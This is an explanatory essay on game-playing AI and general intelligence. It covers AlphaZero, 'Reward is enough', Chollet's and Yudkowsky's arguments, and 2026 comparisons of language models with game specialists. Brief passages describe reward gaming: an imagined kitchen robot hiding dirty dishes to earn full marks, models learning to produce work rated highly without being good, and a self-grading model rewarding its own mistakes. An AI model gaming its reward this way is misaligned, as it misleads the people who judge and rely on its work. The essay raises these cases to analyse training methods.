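"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind position paper, classifies AI systems by performance and generality. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The performance levels run from "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults) to "Superhuman", better than everyone. A system is either narrow or general. To count as general at a given level, it must reach that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

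Morris and colleagues classify AlphaZero as "Superhuman Narrow AI" and AlphaGo as "Exceptional Narrow AI". KataGo is harder to classify because it beats the best professionals but loses to an amateur who knows its weakness. Read strictly, the "Superhuman" criterion of "outperforms 100% of humans" excludes it.

The grid rates what a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it. AlphaZero, which taught itself three games, therefore shares a cell with Stockfish, which people built for chess. The two-way split between narrow and general is also coarse, a criticism that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. Such a scale could separate AlphaZero from DeepMind's XLand agents,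 which handled a wide range of fairly simple tasks.

Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks a general system must master. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to their grid, proposes a list of human cognitive abilities to test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises another definition, from 2025, under which an AI must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. AlphaZero would fail either test because it cannot process language.

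| Definition | AlphaZero's trained chess network | AlphaZero's learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Very low | Higher, but unusable in most environments |
| Chollet | No score, because it is a product of learning | Low |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman, narrow | Not rated |

None of the three counts the trained network as generally intelligent, and hardly anyone claims it is. People disagree mainly about whether the method that produced it could also produce general intelligence.

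### "Reward is enough"

Four leading reinforcement-learning researchers, including AlphaGo's David Silver, think it could. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue roughly as follows:

1. In a rich environment, an agent can earn a lot of reward only if it has many abilities. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places.
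2. An agent that keeps learning how to earn more reward will eventually acquire the abilities that its environment keeps demanding.
3. A powerful learning agent in an environment as rich as the human world would therefore become generally intelligent.

"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero as one of its main examples. Earlier Go researchers treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had great trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of these skills together, and it was rewarded only for winning.

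Chollet's account of chess challenges the claim about rich environments. In the 1970s, many researchers thought a program would need general planning, memory and reasoning abilities to play chess well, because people use them. Programs then won without most of these abilities. A reward depends on results, so an agent may find a shortcut that avoids the ability its designers hoped for, as the *Pong* agents did by watching the opponent's paddle. Supporters of the claim can reply that the human world is too varied for shortcuts to work for long. That is plausible, but nobody knows how varied an environment has to be to rule them out.

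The hypothesis is hard to test, because if an agent fails to become general, a supporter can always say that its environment was too simple. But it does make predictions, so Herbert Roitblat goes too far in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) when he calls it so vague that it is almost meaningless. It predicts that one simple reward can produce skills nobody specified, and AlphaZero confirmed this on a small scale. It also predicts that AlphaZero would be narrow, because winning at Go never requires language. AlphaZero's narrowness therefore isn't evidence against the hypothesis.

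Silver and colleagues claim that a learner will acquire whatever abilities its environment demands, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience this takes, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. Agents have failed in this way at Nim and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from more than reward. It can also learn by predicting what it will observe next or by watching others, as long as this helps it earn more reward later. This makes the hypothesis more believable but game agents weaker evidence for it, since AlphaZero learned without watching others.

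Other critics object to a single reward. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published reply, argues that one number cannot capture some aspects of intelligence and that agents should pursue several objectives. Silver and colleagues had already argued that a single number can combine several goals by weighting them. Glukhov (2022) compares the hypothesis to the economist's picture of people as pure profit-seekers and to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues say their view differs from behaviourism because their agents can build up and use an internal state.

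### From games to other tasks

Richard Sutton, one of the four, had already drawn a broader conclusion from games. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes them. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

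The speech and vision examples show that the pattern isn't confined to games. But those systems learned from recordings and images that people had collected, while AlphaZero generated its own data. A faster computer gives a Go program more games to learn from, but it doesn't increase the number of patients a medical system can learn from. The history supports Sutton's advice to prefer general methods, but it doesn't show that self-play will work wherever there is enough computing power.

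In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) credit large language models, which learn mainly from human text, with a sweeping level of generality. But they argue that imitation alone will not take AI far beyond human knowledge, and that human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). Future agents would therefore learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into eras of simulation, human data and experience (The Decoder, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*). AlphaZero belongs to the first. By their account, game agents show what learning from experience can do inside a simulator, and the move to the real world is still to come.

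Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue this idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Learning from experience* (2026) says the company reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round.

### Did practice buy the skill?

Chollet argues that game agents' victories are weak evidence of general intelligence, because a developer can produce skill through extensive practice. He imagines a program that stores every situation it encounters, along with a good action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. This program barely generalises, but with enough examples it could play any video game well. Game agents train in simulators that provide almost unlimited examples, so their skill need not reflect general ability.

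For scale, a Go or chess professional who played five serious games a day for 30 years would play about 55,000 games. A Dota 2 professional who played eight hours a day for ten years would play for the equivalent of 3.3 years non-stop. Both assumptions are generous.

| Agent | Practice | Equivalent in professional careers |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 29 million games | About 530 |
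| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | About 800 |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years, by Chollet's figure | About 13,500 |

AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol partway through its training, after roughly 2.5 million games. That is still about as many games as a human player would play in 45 careers.

Chollet's lookup program is a poor model of AlphaZero, but that doesn't make AlphaZero more general. At about 80 moves a game, its chess training covered some 3.5 billion positions, a negligible share of the 10⁴⁷ possible ones, so it had to learn patterns that apply to new positions. Chollet would call this *local generalisation*, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind. He reserves *broad generalisation* for systems that cope with situations their developers did not foresee, such as a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen.

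Comparing the number of games played is also unfair to the agents, because people bring earlier knowledge to a new game, as the *Frostbite* players did, and professionals learn from teachers and books. Chollet accepts that some human knowledge is inborn and wants tests to allow for it. But that knowledge did not evolve for Go in particular and helps a person learn many different things, whereas the millions of matches AlphaZero plays to learn a game help it only with that game.

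Gary Marcus reaches a similar conclusion by stressing how much structure people built into AlphaGo Zero, which corresponds to the priors in Chollet's equation. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AlphaGo learned nothing it could use outside Go, whereas parents hope that chess will teach their children ways of thinking that help them in other areas.

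These arguments are convincing about the trained agents, but they don't show that massive practice can never produce generality. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent also needed enormous amounts of training, but its tasks kept changing, and it learned to adapt to unfamiliar ones. Chollet also wrote in 2019 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games, but this is no longer true of their method. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents AlphaProof, an AlphaZero-inspired DeepMind agent that searches for mathematical proofs. Dharna and colleagues list other uses of reinforcement learning, including controlling the plasma in fusion reactors and designing computer chips.

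### The argument from speed

AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to better than any human in about a day and a half. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of a long-running debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. In 2008, Yudkowsky had argued that one project with a few deep insights might race ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected slower progress across many organisations, because he thought ability in most fields depends on a large stock of specific knowledge and tools.

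Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) argues from AlphaGo Zero's success at Go that AI could pass people quickly in many fields. Go players had built up their knowledge over many centuries, so the game was a fair test of how much such knowledge is worth. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better than its predecessors, with a simple design from a single laboratory. Yudkowsky reasoned that if accumulated knowledge is such a weak barrier in Go, it may be weak elsewhere too.

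Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit statistical models far better than anyone can by hand, but even together, such tools never came close to general intelligence. He saw AlphaGo Zero as a valuable new tool of this kind and doubted that it was close to the last one needed for general intelligence.

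Go was also unusually easy to master without human knowledge, because everything about good play follows from the rules and a program can rediscover it by playing. The boiling point of a new compound or the wording of a country's tax law doesn't follow from any rules that a program could be given in advance. The result is good evidence that a program doesn't need human expertise where it can generate its own, but weak evidence about other fields.

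The day and a half is also a misleading measure of speed. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 150 moves a game, they would have taken more than nine years if played one after another. The run was short because the computers played many games at once.

Research progressed much more slowly. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, estimated that machines took about 50 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best players in chess, nearly 40 in draughts and more than 30 in Go. In StarCraft, they took about 20 years to go from beginner to professional level. In image recognition, they took about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

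These figures count against the idea that the range between weak and strong humans is so small that AI will usually cross it almost at once. AI could still cross it quickly once researchers have the right method, as AlphaGo's rapid rise past the professionals suggests. But AlphaGo Zero's quick run came after decades of work on Go programs, and its design took researchers that long to find.

### What games provide

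Games give a learning agent four things that most other tasks lack, and the arguments rely on them to different degrees.

| Provided by the game | What it does for the agent | Arguments that rely on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Allow unlimited, accurate practice in a simulator | Yudkowsky's argument from speed, Chollet's claim that practice buys skill |
| Cheap resets | Let the agent lose millions of games without harm | The same two |
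| A clear score | Tells the agent reliably whether it succeeded | "Reward is enough", the "Era of Experience" |
| An opponent of equal strength | Keeps the task difficult but not impossible | Yudkowsky's argument from speed |

Relying on these features weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because his conclusion is about fields that lack them, but it supports Chollet's point that games make skill unusually easy to acquire. The "Bitter Lesson" as a historical claim doesn't depend on any of the four features, but using it to predict that self-play will succeed in a new field depends on all of them.

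Mathematical proof shares three features with board games. AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so it has exact rules, can retry without penalty and gets a definite verdict on each proof. Unlike a board-game agent, it has no opponent to supply problems of the right difficulty, so its developers automatically translated millions of problems into Lean. For the hardest ones, the agent practises on variations of the problem it is trying to solve.

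Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness. It would lack four things that a game can provide. No simulator reproduces every kitchen exactly, a dropped plate stays broken, and the robot has no equal to compete with. It would also lack a reliable score, because the score would come from a person who occasionally inspects the room, and the robot could earn full marks by hiding the dirty dishes in a cupboard.

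## How general-purpose models compare with game specialists

AlphaZero's chess network can only play chess. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can draft a contract, repair a program and explain a chess opening, but they play chess far worse than a free chess app on a phone.

The general-purpose models are *large language models*, networks trained first to predict human-written text and then to follow instructions and reason. They usually play a game by reading the position as text and writing a move.

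Language models have improved quickly at chess. When Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform, launched its Game Arena for these models in August 2025, an announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* said that they played "not very well". Four months later, *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one of the models it rated, OpenAI's o3, was better than the average chess.com user.

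### Chess and poker in November 2026

Two sources rate the current models at chess. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, by chessbenchllm, includes programs of known strength among the models' opponents, so its ratings can be compared with those of human players on the website Lichess. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 147,015 matches between 39 models in Game Arena's ten games. It rates the models only against each other, with the weakest in each game set at 0.

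| Model | Chess, chessbenchllm | Legal moves at first attempt | Chess, Game Arena | Poker, Game Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2,243 (13 games) | 99.8% | 1,648 | Not rated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,996 (61 games) | 99.5% | 1,437 | 439 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,867 (11 games) | 98.2% | 1,315 | Not rated |
| GPT-5.5 | 523 (47 games) | 98.0% | 1,245 | 412 |

The first column gives each model's best rating from more than one game. GPT-6.2 Astra has no rating in either source.

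Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2,243 corresponds to roughly 2,130 on the international chess federation's scale, the level of a strong club player. This estimate is based on only 13 games, so its true rating could plausibly be 200 points higher or lower. The best humans are rated around 2,800, and a player 670 points below them would score about 2% against them. Programs such as Stockfish are much stronger than the best humans.

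A language model's chess rating depends partly on the test. Game Arena ranks GPT-5.5 ninth of 39 at chess, about 190 points behind GPT-6 Astra, while chessbenchllm puts it almost 1,500 points behind. Small differences in how the tests present the position or handle illegal moves may account for this discrepancy.

Poker is harder to judge. The ratings cover 28 models and stop in early October, before Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were added. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 22 points. No specialist program took part, so the ratings can't show how well these models would play against Libratus or how exploitable they are.

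Four in a Row, a version of Connect Four, allows models to be measured against perfect play. Researchers solved the game in 1988, and the first player can always win. Models in Game Arena take turns going first, so a perfect player would average at least 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the second-placed Gemini 4 Argon by 87 points, which implies that Argon scores about 38% against it. Even the second-best of the 39 models therefore makes mistakes in a game that a simple program can play perfectly.

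### Illegal moves

A model whose moves are legal 98.2% of the time has only a 48% chance of getting through a 40-move game without attempting an illegal one. At 99.8%, the chance is 92%.

ChessBench (2026) treats illegal moves as direct evidence that a model has lost track of the board. In its July ranking, the best model scored 0.915 for "coherence", compared with about 1 for anyone who knows the rules. That ranking predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

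The comparison with specialists is less fair than it looks, because AlphaZero and even MuZero receive a list of the legal moves in the current position. Language models also make far fewer illegal moves when given one. In *ChessArena* (2026), a test of 13 older models, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking made illegal moves 8.7% of the time without the list and 0.3% with it. But a legal move can still be bad, and none of the 13 models beat Maia-1100, the network that imitates weak amateurs. Some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

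### Playing unaided, reasoning and writing a program

The size of the gap between general-purpose models and game specialists depends on what the general-purpose model is allowed to do before it moves. It can answer almost at once, write out a long chain of reasoning first, or write a program that chooses its moves.

Chessbenchllm tests many models at several reasoning settings:

| Model | Lowest setting tested | Medium | High |
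|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 (minimal) | 1,866 | 1,755 |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 (none) | 464 | 378 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,225 (low) | 1,507 | 1,587 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2,150 (low) | 2,243 | 2,101 (one game) |

Some reasoning usually improves a model's play a great deal, though GPT-5.5 remained weak at every reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 1,500 rating points between the minimal and medium settings, rising from below a program that moves at random (rated 400) to the level of a good amateur. Reasoning beyond that level brings small or uncertain gains.

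Reasoning in words is also a slow way to search. In Game Arena, Gemini 4 Carbon wrote about 16,000 tokens, or pieces of words, for each chess move. If it needed 20 tokens to consider a position, it could consider about 800 positions per move. AlphaZero examined that many in a hundredth of a second. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says the models instead use pattern recognition to narrow down the moves, much as people do. The evidence is that their written reasoning mentions ideas such as king safety and pawn structure, though a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it chose the move.

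A language model can play strong chess if its training is devoted to it, so the type of network does not explain the gap. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a language model of a standard design, trained on chess, with an estimated rating of 2,630 from games against Stockfish at reduced strength. The developers of general-purpose models have other priorities. Chessbenchllm rates GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does no step-by-step reasoning, at 1,643, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's best rating, possibly because the older model kept more of what it learned from written records of chess games.

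The gap between general-purpose models and game specialists narrows most when the model can write a program to play the game. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Coding Agents Build Chess Engines From Scratch*, a programmer asked AI agents in March 2026 to write chess programs in 12 programming languages with minimal guidance. Some of the programs exceeded 2,000 Elo.

Claude wrote the code for Sable, a chess program, in about a week, including a small neural network that evaluates positions. Dylan (2026), who presented the program in *Sable 1.6* on a forum for chess programmers, puts its strength at about 3,200 on a rating list for chess programs. Claude's own ratings on chessbenchllm in mid-2026 were no higher than about 1,200. The two scales differ, but with a gap this large, the program was almost certainly far stronger than the model that wrote it.

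Dylan directed the work, ran the training and testing on his own computer, and reported the results to Claude. He dropped several supposed improvements that proved useless in these tests. He says the knowledge of chess programming came largely from Claude.

Sable is a specialist that can only play chess, and Claude could draw on decades of published work on building chess programs. Sable shows that a general-purpose model can help produce a strong specialist for a well-studied game. Building an agent like Ataraxos for a game without that literature would be a harder test.

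### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series François Chollet started, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100%. Some other recent models scored far lower, including Grok 4.7, from September, at 10.05% and Inkling 2 Small, from November, at 2.55%.

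ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline came from about 500 members of the public and is the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

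Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. In one version of the test, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserved Astra's earlier reasoning between moves, and it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning set to "none". The near-perfect score therefore reflects both the model and this software.

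In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened in the game. So it can build small specialist programs for games that are new to it, although these games are much simpler than chess.

By contrast, the specialist agent Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself to learn Stratego, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), and none of that practice would help it with an ARC game. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned new tasks within a few attempts, but only inside the simulated world where it had trained.

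However, the two achievements are measured against different people. Ataraxos beat one of the best Stratego players in history. Astra, after an enormous amount of general training, beat the typical member of the public at games that take minutes to learn. ARC-AGI-3 tests only how quickly a player learns a game, which is a different ability from mastering it.

### Proof search as a game

Game agents have also influenced how general-purpose models learn. The clearest link is AlphaProof, which treats proving a theorem in the proof-checking language Lean as a game for one player:

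1. **The position** is a list of what the agent still has to prove and the facts it may use.
2. **A move** is a line of Lean code called a tactic, such as "split this into two cases". There is no fixed list of moves, so a network proposes a few promising ones.
3. **The referee** is Lean. It rejects an invalid tactic, and it answers a valid one with the new position.
4. **The game ends** when nothing remains to prove. Each step costs one point, which encourages short proofs.

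Suppose AlphaProof has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. It can split the problem into two cases, one for even n and one for odd n. Because it has to prove both, it values the position by the harder case. If its network estimates that one case needs two more steps and the other five, the position has a value of −5, and the move that led to it has a value of −6 because that move counts as a step too.

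This resembles a game in which an opponent always chooses the hardest case for the agent. The search and training are otherwise much like AlphaZero's, but the network learns from completed proofs instead of won games.

AlphaZero learned without human examples, but AlphaProof's network first learned from text about mathematics and programming, then from about 300,000 proof steps that people had written. AlphaProof practiced on some 80 million Lean statements, which another model had translated from about a million problems. A mistranslated problem could still be useful, because the agent could learn from proving or disproving the statement as written.

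AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and a separate DeepMind program solved the geometry problem. People translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, general-purpose models had overtaken it. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limits. The comparison is inexact because the problems were different. Still, a specialist's lead in mathematics disappeared in about a year, while chess specialists remain far ahead of general-purpose models.

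### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

General-purpose models developed their abilities partly through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with a known result or code that must pass tests. Training then makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version in January 2025, in its paper on the model R1. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each earns a reward, r, of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i is

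Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, with a limit on the size of each update, as in the PPO method that OpenAI Five used. DeepSeek's version needs no value function because it uses the group's average instead.

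DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after the model had learned to predict text, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. During this training, its success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also became much longer, although length was not rewarded, because working through a problem for longer made a correct answer more likely.

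The second thing that carried over from game agents is using computation before answering. AlphaGo Zero gained over 2,000 Elo points from search. R1-Zero benefited in a comparable but cruder way: its success rate rose to 86.7% when it answered each competition question 64 times and gave its most common answer.

AlphaZero's tree search was harder to apply to language models. DeepSeek tried it and gave up, because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game and the team could not train a value function to judge unfinished reasoning well enough. AlphaProof avoids much of this problem because Lean divides a proof into clear moves and checks each one.

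The same kind of training has since helped with open research problems. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument that settled Erdős problem 728, a question about when one product of factorials divides another. Harmonic's specialised system, Aristotle, turned the argument into a proof checked in Lean. Later models have solved much harder problems.

OpenAI disclosed that it uses reinforcement learning to train such models to reason, and that their data include public web pages, licensed material and text from users and trainers. It did not publish the training problems or the amount of computation, so outsiders can't tell how much of the mathematical ability came from human text and how much from practice.

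### What self-play had and language models lack

A self-play opponent improves along with the agent, but a fixed set of problems doesn't get harder as a model improves. If a model's eight answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from them.

One solution is to let the model set its own problems. In a 2025 method called Absolute Zero, a model invents programming puzzles and tries to solve them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model earns a reward for inventing puzzles that it solves only some of the time, and these partly replace the challenge an opponent provides. But *CoSPlay* (2026) describes Absolute Zero's gains as limited for its very high training costs. The name is also a little misleading, because the model had already learned from human text and only the puzzles were free of human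 data.

A score is even harder to replace. *SPADE* (2026) lists two attempts to do without an outside check. In SPIN, a model learns to tell its own answers from human ones and to write more like the human ones, so it has nothing left to learn once the two are indistinguishable. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model grades its own answers. If it can't recognise some kind of mistake, it may reward that mistake repeatedly, much as KataGo's two copies shared a blind spot about rings of stones.

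When general-purpose models are trained on mathematics and programming, their answers can be checked as reliably as the rules of Go determine the winner of a game. For an essay or a business plan, the reward has to come from the judgement of a person or another model, and the model being trained can learn to produce work that is rated highly without being good.

General-purpose models also get much of their breadth from human text. R1-Zero could learn from its own attempts because training on human text had already enabled it to interpret the questions and solve some of them. An agent that started with random output would almost never write a correct solution, just as an agent that moved at random almost never captured the enemy general in *Generals.io*.

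### Have these models closed the gap between narrow and general ability?

The case for general-purpose models is strong in one respect, their range. A single model can play ten games, learn new ones from a few dozen actions, prove theorems and write a chess program that plays better than any person. No specialist agent can do more than a small part of this, and no system could in 2019.

Game Arena also provides some evidence that the models have a general strength across games. Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra hold the top four places overall, and they keep those places when Plomecka and colleagues leave out any one of the ten games.

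But the results for individual games are very uneven. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first in six of the nine games it played and second in two. In the ninth, a children's pencil-and-paper game called Dots and Boxes, it ranks last of 39 models, although it wrote more per move than any other model. Its rating there implies that Claude Fable 5.2 would beat it more than 99% of the time. The cause might be bad strategy or trouble with the format of its moves, but either would be a strange failure for the best chess player in the group.

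Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in an earlier release, and their direct matches show how much an average can hide:

| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action | 54 | 1 | 13 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Opus 5 was much better than Sol at four board games but lost every chess game. The amount of reasoning may explain some of this, since Opus 5 wrote two to three times as much as Sol per turn in most of the board games it won, and Sol wrote twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining. It can't explain the chess results, because the two wrote about the same amount in those games.

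Some of the unevenness comes from the tests. When Game Arena's organisers updated the software that connects models to the games, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 points overall without any change to the model. That gain is larger than the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.5, and it suggests that some apparent weaknesses are problems in communication between the model and the game.

ARC Prize doesn't claim Astra's score amounts to general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have a definite end. R&D World reports that AI agents working as independent researchers for six days could run experiments and write papers, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments.

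General-purpose models can play a wide range of games, but specialists remain far stronger at particular games. A separate problem is that a general-purpose model's ability varies between games in ways that are hard to predict. Carbon's chess results, for example, gave no indication that it would come last at Dots and Boxes. People are uneven too, and a chess grandmaster may be a poor poker player, but practice explains most of that difference, so it is fairly easy to predict.
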